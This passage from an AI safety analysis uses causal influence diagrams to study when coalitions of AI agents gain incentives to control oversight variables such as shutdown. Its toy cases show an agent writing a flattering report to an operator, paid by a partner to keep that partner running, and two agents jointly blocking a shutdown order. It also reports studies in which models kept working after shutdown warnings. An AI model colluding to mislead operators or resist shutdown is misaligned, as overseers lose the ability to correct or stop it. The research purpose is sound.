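If a coalition would gain from controlling X, typically at least one member would gain from controlling it alone. Suppose that every member's policy is already a best response to the others', and that setting X differently would raise the coalition's total utility even if nobody changed policy. The total can rise only if at least one member's utility rises, so that member would gain from controlling X by itself.

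The exceptions are cases where control is beneficial only if several members also change what they do. Suppose a gate is shut, and two agents each receive 10 if it is open and both walk through. Each agent loses 0.2 by trying. If each expects the other to stay where it is, neither would gain from opening the gate, because walking through alone brings no reward. If the gate were opened and both walked through, the pair would gain 20 − 0.4 = 19.6.

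Joining a coalition can also reduce the value of control, as the last row of the table shows. When A sees the coin and cooperates with B, the pair can match whatever the coin shows, so fixing the coin would only prevent the loss of 0.2 that A takes half the time.

Value of control is a poor guide to what a coalition adds because it ignores whether anyone can influence the variable. In an example from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not it could cause this. In a group, one agent may have an interest in a variable that it cannot influence but that another agent, with no interest in it, can. Together they have both the interest and the means, and instrumental control is the concept that covers this case.

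### Paths from one member's decision to another's utility

In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a content recommender chooses posts to show a user and receives a reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. The paper suggests instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The user's later opinions then no longer affect the recommender's utility, so the incentive disappears.

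Now add a second agent, in a constructed extension of the example. It sells advertising, takes no part in choosing posts and earns money from actual clicks. It would gain if the user's opinions changed in a way that produced more clicks, but it can't change them. The redesigned recommender can change them but has nothing to gain. The diagram of the two agents contains the path

recommender's choice of posts → user's opinions → actual clicks → seller's utility.

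This is a cross-member path, which is a directed path from one member's decision, through a variable, to another member's utility. The redesign removed the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions, but a coalition of the two agents can still have that incentive.

A coalition can have an instrumental control incentive on X only if a directed path runs from some member's decision through X to some member's utility. Suppose there is no such path. Then either no member's decision leads to X, or X leads to no member's utility, since otherwise the two paths would join at X. In the first case, X(π′) equals X for every alternative policy π′ and every outcome of the disturbances, so substituting X(π′) for X changes nothing. In the second case, changing X does not affect U(C).

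This argument adapts the single-agent proof in *Agent Incentives* and works for any number of decisions. It requires outsiders' policies to stay fixed, but the members need not share information or weight their utilities equally.

The converse is easy to show when no other decision lies on the path between the two members. Consider a model in which the first member chooses 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, the second member's utility equals the last copied value, and every other utility is constant. Every optimal joint policy then chooses 1, and replacing X with the value it would have taken if the first member had chosen 0 lowers the coalition's utility from 1 to 0. So at least one model with this diagram has the incentive, and has it for these two members alone.

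### Why checking pairs is enough

However large a coalition is, any path that could give it an instrumental control incentive on X starts at one member's decision and ends at one member's utility. If the decision and the utility belong to the same agent, that agent passes the path test for X on its own. Otherwise, the two owners pass it as a pair. So if no single agent or pair passes the test, no larger coalition can have the incentive.

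Checking only single agents and pairs takes much less work than checking every coalition. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions, but only 10 of these are single agents and 45 are pairs. For a given oversight variable, the analyst can list the agents whose decisions lead to the variable and the agents whose utilities it affects, instead of going through every pair. Each combination of an agent from the first list with an agent from the second deserves a closer look.

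The result is about diagrams, and in a particular model the incentive may still require a larger coalition. Suppose a lock opens only if three agents turn their keys at once, and each agent leaves its key alone by default. Then all three agents together can affect the lock, but no pair can. The diagram still admits the incentive for a pair, because it has an arrow from each key to the lock, and in other models with the same arrows one or two keys would be enough. Checking pairs therefore shows which variables could be at risk, but not how many agents would have to cooperate.

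### When the path runs through someone else's decision

A path from one member's decision to another's utility may pass through a third agent's decision. Suppose a reporter sees the coin and writes a report, 0 or 1. A picker sees the report but not the coin, picks 0 or 1, and loses 0.2 if it picks 1. A recipient gets 10 if the pick matches the coin. The members of a coalition do not pool their information here, so the report is the picker's only source. The path through the report is

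reporter's decision → report → picker's decision → recipient's utility.

The reporter, the picker and the recipient together have an instrumental control incentive on the report, although no pair of them does. The picker gains nothing from a match, so outside a coalition it always picks 0. The reporter and the recipient therefore have no such incentive, because nobody acts on the report. The reporter and the picker have none because neither receives the 10, and the picker and the recipient have none because they cannot influence what the report contains. All three can raise their total from 5 to 9.9 by having the picker follow an accurate report. If the report were instead what it would have been under a policy of always writing 0, the total would fall back to 5.

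Here the path test flags the reporter and the recipient, even though they have no incentive while the picker ignores the report, because the test treats the picker as an ordinary node whose policy might pass the report on. An analyst who knows that the picker ignores the report might delete the arrow from the report to the picker's decision. The test would then flag no pair, and the analyst could miss the incentive that the three agents have together. Checking pairs is therefore enough only if the diagram keeps every arrow into an outsider's decision, including those the outsider currently has no reason to use.

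When the agent in the middle belongs to the coalition, a path may exist even though no incentive is possible. If the picker could see the coin itself, some optimal joint policy would ignore the report. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, state a related condition for intentional manipulation. An agent can intend to obtain an outcome by manipulating a variable only if there is a path through that variable on which, for each later decision, the observation connecting that decision to the path is useful.

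Outsiders who adapt are a more serious problem, because they can create influence that follows no path in the diagram, as the critic did in the actor-critic example. Hammond and colleagues represent such dependencies with mechanised games, which add nodes to the diagram for each agent's decision rule and for the parameters that govern every other variable. Arrows show which of these nodes each decision rule depends on. The proof that a path is necessary covers only the original diagram, so an analyst who expects an overseer to change its policy in response to the coalition needs the mechanised version.

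### Criteria for several decisions

If all the members of a coalition decide at the same time with the same information, the analyst can merge their decisions into one. Two agents with two options each become one decision-maker with four options, and the published results for a single decision then apply. If the members act one after another, the analyst needs results for several decisions, and research on these is most advanced for value of information.

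Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, treat one decision-maker that makes several decisions and maximises the sum of several utility nodes. Formally, this is the same as the default coalition with its outsiders' policies fixed. They require the diagram to be soluble, meaning that one can put the decisions in an order such that the best rule for each decision does not depend on the rules followed at earlier ones. To test for this, one adds to every decision an extra parent that represents its policy. For each decision D in the order, it must then hold that

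Π(earlier) ⊥ U(D) given D and the parents of D,

where Π(earlier) stands for the policies of the earlier decisions and, as before, U(D) stands for the utility nodes that D can affect.

A diagram is always soluble if the agent making each decision knows all earlier decisions and everything observed at them. A coalition that pools its observations does not quite meet this condition, because its members might not see each other's choices. But adding the missing links doesn't change the best value the coalition can attain. The coalition can do just as well without randomising, and a member who knows the joint plan and has the same observations as an earlier member can then work out what that member chose. With these links added, the default coalition's diagram is soluble.

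The criterion for value of information extends the single-decision one. The analyst deletes the information links from nonrequisite observations one at a time, because deleting one link can make another observation nonrequisite, but the order of deletion does not affect the result. A chance variable X can have value of information for a decision if and only if the link from X to that decision remains. X can have value of information for the coalition if and only if at least one of its links to a member's decision remains.

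The "if" half was the hard part to prove because one decision can substitute for another, which matters for coalitions. Suppose two members both see a coin, and the pair earns a point if the second member's pick matches it. The first member doesn't need to see the coin, because the second can match it unaided. To construct a case where the first does need to see it, van Merwijk and colleagues add another task. The first member chooses which of two hidden bits the second sees. The second then names a position and states the bit at that position. The pair earns one point if the stated bit is correct and another if the position matches the coin. The pair can be certain of both points only if the first member reveals the bit whose position matches the coin, so the first member has to see the coin.

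Their application resembles oversight. At each step, a human with a fixed policy suggests an action and an AI system decides what to do. The criterion shows that the suggestions can be valuable to the system because they carry information about the reward.

The theorem does not cover the value of observing an earlier decision. If two members only want to choose the same number, the second does not need to see the first's choice, because they can agree on a number in advance. The criterion would still classify the earlier choice as requisite. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave this problem, the other incentive concepts, and diagrams with several agents for future work.

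For response incentives and value of control, one direction of the single-agent result carries over to soluble diagrams. Deleting nonrequisite links never lowers the best attainable value, so some optimal joint policy does not use them. If no directed path leads from X to any member's decision after these deletions, this policy does not respond to X, and there is no response incentive. Similarly, if no directed path leads from X to any member's utility after the deletions, X has no value of control. This argument does not establish that a surviving path always makes the incentive possible.

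### Members who know different things

Coalitions whose members have separate information usually have insoluble diagrams. Carey, Lee and Evans give a simple case. The first member sees a random bit, the second sees only the first's choice, and the reward is 1 if the second's choice equals the bit. They can always succeed, because the first can copy the bit and the second can copy the first. If the second couldn't see the first's choice, they would succeed only half the time, so observing it is worth 0.5 in expected reward. An advance agreement was enough for the two members who only wanted to choose the same number, but it can't replace the observation here, because the bit is random and only the first member sees it.

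In insoluble diagrams, an observation is still worthless if it is nonrequisite or if the member's decision cannot affect the coalition's utility. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger criterion that can rule out more observations. By 2024, nobody had shown whether it identifies every worthless observation that can be identified from the diagram alone.

Carey and colleagues prove that one of its requirements is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. Their theorem has three conditions. First, every decision must have a directed path to the outcome. Second, every observation must be d-connected to the outcome given the decision it informs and the other observations available at that decision. Third, each decision's policy must be d-connected to the outcome given the other decisions, the observations available at them, and any decisions that these determine. If all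 three conditions hold, every observation in the diagram has value in some model.

The proof has to account for how much one member can tell another. In one diagram, a decision-maker can work out everything that matters and send it to a colleague in a single bit, which makes the colleague's own observation redundant. The proof restores the observation's value by giving the first decision-maker more information than its message can hold. It sees one of two hidden bits and that bit's position, but can send only one bit. The colleague has to state either hidden bit together with its position. If the colleague can observe the position of the bit the first decision-maker saw, the message can carry the bit's value and the two always succeed. Otherwise, they succeed at most 75% of the time. An overseer who narrows the channel between two agents can therefore make some observations more valuable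 to them.

For coalitions whose members act at different times, the position is as follows.

| Concept | When the diagram can rule it out | When a positive test shows it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Soluble diagrams; partly in insoluble ones | Soluble diagrams, for chance variables; some insoluble ones |
| Response incentive | Soluble diagrams, by the derivation above | Proved for a single decision |
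| Value of control | Soluble diagrams, by the derivation above | Proved for a single decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | Any diagram, by the path argument | Proved for a single decision; by construction, also for a path with no other decision on it |

The path argument works in any diagram, so a finding that a coalition has no instrumental control incentive holds regardless of how its members share information or in what order they act. This is the most important entry for the concern that a coalition might try to control its overseers.

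### What the software computes

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and marks the decision and utility nodes, and the library reports which variables admit each of the four incentives. These checks cover diagrams with a single decision. If the user also supplies probabilities and payoffs, the library can find an optimal policy and calculate a variable's value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues later added their criterion for several decisions.

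The version of the library that Fox and colleagues describe finds equilibria for several agents but not incentives. They list incentives for several agents among the features they hoped to add. In one example, two competing taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and earn less if they stop at the same place. The library finds three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. Only one remains after it excludes those that rely on threats the second taxi would not carry out. The library can also determine which other agents' policies an agent needs to know to choose its own best policy. This would help an analyst decide which outsiders' policies to specify before studying a coalition.

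The single-decision checks still apply to a coalition whose members act together with the same information. The user enters the members' choices as one decision, marks all their utilities as utility nodes, and enters each outsider's decision as a chance node that follows its fixed policy. In the divided coin example, marking only A's utility represents A alone, and marking both utilities represents the pair. The library can also generate random diagrams, which researchers can search for counterexamples to a proposed coalition criterion before trying to prove it.

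### Missing arrows

A program that checks a diagram can't verify that the diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but adds that these often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That helps less with a coalition, because the designers of two agents may each know their own system well without knowing that both can write to the same storage. The number of relationships to check also grows quickly, since ten agents have 90 possible one-way channels from one agent to another.

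A single missing arrow can overturn a negative finding about instrumental control. Suppose that A's work leaves traces in a monitoring log and that nobody's utility depends on the log. The diagram has no path from a member's decision through the log to a member's utility, so it rules the incentive out. But if B can in fact read the log, the true diagram contains the path

A's decision → log → B's decision → B's utility.

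A may then be able to use the log to tell B something B could not otherwise find out, and the coalition can have an incentive to control what the log contains.

If a coalition passes the path test in an incomplete diagram, it also passes in the complete one, because adding an arrow never removes a directed path. An analyst who wants a dependable negative finding should therefore draw every arrow that nobody can confidently exclude. If there is still no path, the finding holds whether or not those arrows belong in the diagram. The drawback is that the test will flag more variables that turn out to be harmless.

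A missing arrow can make the value of information look too high or too low. In the earlier example, where B sees the coin and A picks, showing A the coin is worth 4.9 to the pair only if they cannot communicate. An analyst who overlooks a channel from B to A may hide the coin from A, which achieves nothing because B can still tell A about it. The analyst also misses a response incentive, since A's decision depends on the coin through B's message.

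## When does a coalition have an incentive to control shutdown that no member has?

A coalition can have an incentive to control shutdown that no member has if one agent can influence shutdown and another has an interest in it. The same can happen when every agent wants to stay on but none can affect shutdown alone. A coalition can also lack an incentive that each of its members has. The three cases below are constructed from the cited definitions, not taken from published papers.

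### One agent has the means and another the motive

Suppose we split the single agent in the original shutdown example into two. Agent A writes a report on agent B's work, and an operator reads it and decides whether to switch B off. A can write a plain report (a = 0) or spend some effort on making B's work look better than it is (a = 1). The probability of shutdown is 0.5 after a plain report and 0.1 after a flattering one. The utilities are

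U(A) = 1 − 0.2a and U(B) = 10(1 − S),

and nothing B does affects S.

Acting alone, A writes the plain report, because flattery would lower its utility by 0.2. A has no instrumental control incentive on S, whatever the numbers, because no path leads from S to A's utility. B would gain 5 from being able to set S, but it has no decision that influences S, so it has no instrumental control incentive either.

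The pair's summed utility equals the single agent's utility, so the earlier calculation still applies. The pair does best with a flattering report, which yields 9.8, compared with 6 for a plain one. It also has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown, which comes from the cross-member path a → S → U(B).

Value of control would be misleading here, as in the divided coin example. Control of S is worth 5 to B alone when A writes plain reports, but only 1.2 to A and B as a pair.

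This can matter even if A and B do not care about each other's utility. Suppose B can transfer utility to A in return for a flattering report. The effort of flattery lowers A's utility by 0.2, and the report raises B's expected utility from 5 to 9, so any transfer between 0.2 and 4 leaves both better off. A transfer of 2.1 splits the gain equally, at 1.9 each. The pair would gain from flattery as long as the effort lowered A's utility by less than 4, which is the reduction in the chance of shutdown (0.4) multiplied by what B has at stake (10). An overseer could change these numbers, for example by auditing reports.

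The form of the payment affects what a single-agent analysis would find. If B can't see which report A wrote, it can instead promise A an amount p if B is still running afterwards. A then expects 1 + 0.5p from a plain report and 0.8 + 0.9p from a flattering one, so it flatters if p exceeds 0.5. B expects 0.9(10 − p), which is more than 5 if p is below about 4.4. This promise makes A's utility depend on S, so A now has an instrumental control incentive of its own. An analyst who examined A before the deal would not have found this incentive.

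B's offer is also a decision. If the diagram includes it, a path runs from the offer through A's report and S to B's utility, so B passes the path test by itself. The incentive is therefore unique to the pair only if the diagram leaves out the bargaining. This is a reason to check whether an agent has anything to offer an agent that can influence shutdown before concluding that it has no influence itself.

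### Two agents who need each other

Now suppose that two agents each get a utility of 10 if a system keeps running. The system shuts down with probability 0.5 unless both agents act to prevent it, in which case it keeps running. Acting lowers an agent's utility by 1. For example, the system might cancel a shutdown order only if both agents object. The expected utilities, with agent 1's listed first, are as follows.

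| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | 5, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Agent 1 acts | 4, 5 | 9, 9 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, neither agent acts, because acting alone would achieve nothing and lower an agent's payoff from 5 to 4. In the other, both act, because an agent that stopped would see its payoff fall from 9 to 5.

When neither agent acts, neither has an instrumental control incentive on S, because neither can change S alone. Together, they can raise their total from 10 to 18 by both acting. If both acted but S kept the value it has when neither acts, the total would be 10 − 2 = 8. The pair therefore has an instrumental control incentive on S.

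When both act, each agent has the incentive individually. If agent 1 acted but S took the value it would have had without that action, agent 1 would expect 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 9. So the pair has an incentive that its members lack in only one of the two equilibria. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any rational outcome of a game. In the two-key example, both agents do, because of the equilibrium in which both act. The agent that writes reports has the incentive in no rational outcome, unless someone rewards it according to whether B survives.

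As with the lock that needed three keys, the diagram cannot reveal the gap between the pair's incentive and each agent's own. The path test flags each agent separately, and the diagram would look the same if either could prevent shutdown alone. The gap depends on the function that determines S and on what each agent expects the other to do. *Agent Incentives* describes a related limit, which is that results based on the diagram alone do not help compare the strength of different incentives. The path test errs on the side of caution here because it flags both agents. But an analyst who then checked each agent's numbers while holding the other at "do nothing" would clear both agents and miss the incentive they have as a pair.

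Both agents prefer the equilibrium in which both act, so neither has to compensate the other for cooperating. Each only has to think the other is likely enough to act. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will act with probability q, its expected payoff is 4 + 5q from acting and 5 from doing nothing, so it acts if q is more than 0.2. When the action itself reduces an agent's payoff only slightly and the stake is large, a fairly low probability is enough.

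The case extends to n agents of whom at least k must act to affect shutdown. If no agent acts by default, a group has an instrumental control incentive exactly when it has at least k members, because a smaller group cannot affect shutdown. With ten agents and k = 3, none of the 10 single agents or 45 pairs has the incentive, but all 120 groups of three do. If some agents already act by default, correspondingly fewer others are needed.

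When k is at least 2, nobody acting and exactly k agents acting are both equilibria. If k agents act, each of them receives 9 and would receive 5 if it stopped. The others receive 10 for doing nothing, so every agent would prefer k others to act. This problem does not arise with two keys because both agents are needed.

An agent gains from acting only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that exactly k − 1 of the others will act, because its own action makes a difference only in that case. This condition is harder to meet when more agents are required. Suppose that all n agents are needed and each expects every other to act independently with probability q. With two agents, q must be above 20%; with five, above about 67%; and with ten, above about 84%. Copies of one model might well expect one another to act alike, in which case the calculation for independent agents would overstate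 the difficulty of coordination.

### Members who want opposite things

Combining agents can also remove an incentive, as it did for the earlier pair in which A receives 10 if a system stays on and B receives 10 if it is switched off. To see what each would do alone, suppose that each can spend 0.2 on moving the chance of shutdown by 0.4 in the direction it prefers, so that

P(S = 1) = 0.5 − 0.4a + 0.4b,

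where a and b equal 1 if A and B respectively make the effort. Whatever B does, A gains 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 by making the effort, and the same is true of B. In the only equilibrium both make it, their efforts cancel out, and each expects 4.8. Each has an instrumental control incentive on S. If S took the value it would have had without A's effort, for instance, shutdown would have probability 0.9 and A would expect 0.8 instead of 4.8.

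The pair's summed utility is 10 − 0.2(a + b), so a coalition that maximises it leaves the switch alone, and each member expects 5, slightly more than it got from the contest. An overseer who wants agents to keep away from the off switch would therefore prefer the coalition to its members acting separately. The path test still flags the pair, because the diagram contains paths from each decision through S to each utility but cannot show that the two stakes cancel.

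The incentive returns whenever the weights differ. Suppose the coalition counts A's utility at 1.5 times B's. If only A makes the effort, the weighted total is 1.5 × 8.8 + 1 = 14.2, compared with 1.5 × 5 + 5 = 12.5 if neither does. If A made the effort but S took the value it would have had without the effort, the total would be only 12.2, so the pair has an instrumental control incentive on S. A smaller difference in weights also creates the incentive, but the coalition acts on it only if A's weight is more than about 5% above B's. With a smaller difference, the weighted gain from changing S is less than the weighted utility A loses by making the effort.

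Compared with leaving the switch alone, A's effort gains A 3.8 and loses B 4, so A gains too little to compensate B. Two agents free to bargain from a truce would therefore not agree to this plan, and the unequal weights would have to come from something else, such as instructions that favour A's work. If A's stake were 15 instead of 10, its gain would be 5.8, and a transfer to B of between 4 and 5.8 would make the plan attractive to both. An analyst should rely on stakes cancelling only if there is a reason for them to stay equal, such as a fixed sum that the two agents divide.

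### Influence and stakes

A short derivation covers all three cases. Let v(i) be member i's stake, meaning how much more it receives if the system stays on than if it is shut down, and assume that this amount does not depend on anyone's decision. Replacing S with its value under an alternative joint policy π′ then changes the coalition's expected utility by

Σ v(i) × [P(S = 1 | π) − P(S = 1 | π′)],

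where π is the coalition's optimal policy and the sum runs over its members. The coalition has an instrumental control incentive if the stakes do not sum to zero and some alternative policy would change the probability of shutdown. (If there are several optimal policies, the second condition has to hold for each of them.) In the table, influence means the largest change that an agent or pair can make to the probability of shutdown, given what everyone else is doing.

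| Case | Members' influence | Members' stakes | Pair's influence | Pair's total stake | Who has the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering report | 0.4 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 0.4 | 10 | The pair only |
| Two keys, neither acts | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 20 | The pair only |
| Two keys, both act | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 20 | Each member and the pair |
| Opposed, equal weights | 0.4 and 0.4 | 10 and −10 | 0.8 | 0 | Each member only |
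| Opposed, A weighted 1.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 15 and −10 | 0.8 | 5 | Each member and the pair |

Joining a coalition doesn't change what an agent wants in any of these cases. With the flattering report, the pair has an incentive that neither member has because only one agent has influence and only the other has a stake. With the two keys, both agents have stakes, but they have influence only when they combine. With opposed interests, both agents have influence, but their stakes disappear when they combine. The diagram shows a difference between the pair and its members only in the report case.

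The derivation also assumes a single shutdown variable, which may not capture a real shutdown. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a future action or started a program that keeps running independently. Stopping the agent does not stop any of these. It may even trigger a new task, if a program is configured to start one when the agent's regular signal stops.

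Delegation can reduce what an agent loses by being shut down. Suppose B still receives 8 of its 10 after being switched off, because other agents finish its work. B then loses only 2, so a flattering report raises the pair's total by 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.6, down from 3.8. If B kept more than 9.5, the report would not be worth A's effort. This should not reassure an overseer much, because switching off an agent that loses nothing by it may not stop its work. The coalition may instead gain from controlling other variables, such as the records of who delegated what, which the overseer needs to cancel the remaining work. The analyst would have to give each agent its own shutdown variable, add the records as oversight variables, and repeat the analysis for each variable.

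### Do the agents care about shutdown?

In the toy cases, we assume that some agent gains 10 from a system either staying on or going off. If every stake is zero, no coalition gains anything by controlling shutdown, however much influence it has. Whether AI systems will have such stakes is part of a wider debate about the shutdown problem. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

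The classic argument for expecting an agent to have a stake in shutdown is that staying on is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would make an agent's goals easier to achieve from the claim that the agent will pursue it, which this argument tends to conflate. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might likewise recognize that staying on is useful and still not resist being switched off.

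We can add such a scruple to the report case. Suppose that misleading the operator lowers A's utility by a further 3 units, because A cares about honesty. A now needs 3.2 from B, which B will still give. If the scruple is worth more than 3.8, B won't give enough to offset it, and the coalition leaves the report alone. Now suppose the report covers two agents like B, which stay on or go off together. Between them they would give up to 8, enough to outweigh a scruple worth 7. A scruple that would keep an agent from misleading the operator with any one partner may therefore fail to do so in a larger coalition, if the agent treats it as a loss to be weighed against other things. If the agent treats honesty as a fixed limit on what it will do, adding members makes no difference.

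Much of the debate concerns what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. Thornley proves a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or make it more likely to be pressed. He assumes, among other conditions, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its expected later choices, and is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. In the terms of the toy cases, any positive stake leads to interference when interfering has no downside for the agent.

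Thorstad (2026) replies in a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, that this describes what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about the harm should take it into account. Suppose B expects to gain 10 by continuing, and a request makes it assign probability p to losing 100 instead. Its stake becomes 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so B would then prefer to be off.

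This reply works only if the agent cares about the harm or about the wishes of the person asking. Thorstad accepts that someone could restore the argument by assuming the agent cares about neither, but he thinks this assumption needs its own defence. The report case raises a different difficulty, because A writes its report before the operator has decided anything, and a flattering report makes the operator less likely ever to ask B to stop. A preference for complying with requests does not prevent this unless it comes with a preference for letting the operator learn facts that would prompt a request.

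Another argument for expecting a stake comes from how training works. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that meets a situation unlike anything in its training and can either shut down or carry on. The agent has learned one of many reward functions that fit the training equally well but differ about the new situation. If one of these functions makes shutting down optimal, another can be made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Under the swapped function, an agent that gives enough weight to the future does better by carrying on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours carrying on. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, the chance that it favours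 shutdown is at most about a half, and that chance falls as the number of states it can return to increases.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that we can learn nothing from training about behaviour in states it did not include, whereas current systems generalise from what they have learned. He argues that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never come across one. This seems right as a criticism of using the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open what agents generalise from training in which they are rewarded for finishing tasks and seldom interrupted.

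The claim that Thorstad mainly questions is also narrower than the premise the toy cases need. He asks whether we have good reason to think that agents will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, whereas a coalition incentive requires only an ordinary stake in shutdown. He doesn't expect his side to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future systems will do so without substantial intervention.

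Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) still answered further questions 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three models they tested. These results fit a model trying to finish its assigned task at least as well as one that values its own survival.

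*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger set of tests. It inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of agents at work and had seven current models continue from there. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two coding benchmarks and in 1.4% of cases on a set of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model on any of the three was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

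When the models did not comply, Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons they gave. In 12% to 26% of these cases, depending on the setting, the model said the task came first, and in another 5% to 14% it said the work was nearly finished. Many other responses called the request suspicious or gave no reason. Doubt about who was asking clearly mattered. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one benchmark rose from 0% to 23%. But doubt can't explain everything, since 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that the stated reasons may differ from what produced the behaviour.

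If current systems have a stake in staying on because their work is unfinished, that stake should be modest and should disappear when the work is done or cancelled. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the agent was told in the request that its task had been cancelled. However, agents working on the same long project would share this kind of stake even if nobody designed them to value survival, and that shared stake is enough for the two-key case.

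A coalition can have an incentive to control shutdown even if its members rarely resist shutdown when tested alone. Agent A in the report case has no stake in shutdown, so it would have no reason to disobey a request to stop. It could pass every such test and still write the flattering report for a share of B's gain. The objection that agents may not care about shutdown is strongest when it applies to every member. If only the agents with influence don't care, one partner with a large enough stake can still give the coalition the incentive.

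The same problem arises for agents that developers train not to care about shutdown. Building on Thornley's proposals, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, while still collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. If pressing a button gives three extra steps, an ordinary trained agent will press it to reach more coins, but one of these agents presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If every member of a coalition were indifferent in this way, all the stakes would be zero and the coalition would have no incentive to control shutdown. But making only A indifferent would change nothing in the report case, because A never had a stake in S. A would still accept a transfer of 2.1, since it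 leaves A 1.9 better off whether or not the operator switches B off.

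## When is a group of agents accurately described as one agent with its own goal?

So far, the analyst has assumed that each coalition maximises the sum of its members' utilities. A real group may pursue a different goal, or behave in a way that no single goal explains. One can check by replacing the group with a single agent in the model and seeing whether the model still predicts what the group does, both now and under changed circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues have turned this idea into a formal test. The test depends only on the group's behaviour, so a group can pass even if its members have different goals.

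### Policies that adapt

The test starts from a causal definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

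The simplest example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. A quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. If the experimenter moves the cheese on only one trial, the mouse still goes right, because it can't know that the cheese has moved.

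An ordinary diagram shows how the mouse's choice affects its position, but not how its policy depends on where the cheese usually is. To show this, the analyst adds a mechanism variable for each variable, as in the mechanised games earlier. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position contains the chance of slipping, and the one for its decision contains its policy. Arrows run from the chance of slipping and the cheese's usual location to the mouse's policy, because the policy adapts to both.

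Whether a system adapts can depend on how much of its history we include. A thermostat would not change if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat an agent only when combined with the process that created it. They take the same view of most trained policies whose weights no longer change.

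The content recommender from *Agent Incentives* shows why links between mechanisms matter. In the redesign, developers rewarded it for clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the user's later opinions would not affect its utility. But if they train that model on past users' clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that the recommender is then adapting to its own influence on people, even though the ordinary diagram shows no incentive. They conclude that incentive tests on ordinary diagrams are reliable only if no mechanism except an agent's policy depends on other mechanisms.

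Jørgensen and colleagues use a rationality relation to describe how an agent adapts. For each setting of all the other mechanism variables, the relation lists the policies that a certain kind of rational agent with a certain utility might adopt. Under best-response rationality, the list contains every policy that maximises expected utility in that setting. Something is an agent for that utility if, in every setting, the policy it adopts is on the list.

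### Replacing a group with one agent

To test a group, the analyst writes a detailed model that contains every member and a simpler model in which one agent makes the group's decision. The analyst then matches each variable in the simpler model with one or more variables in the detailed model and specifies two translations. The first, τ, translates values. For example, it could turn two members' separate choices into one joint choice. The second, ω, translates changes to mechanisms, such as a new payoff or a new chance of shutdown.

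The simpler model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if

P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

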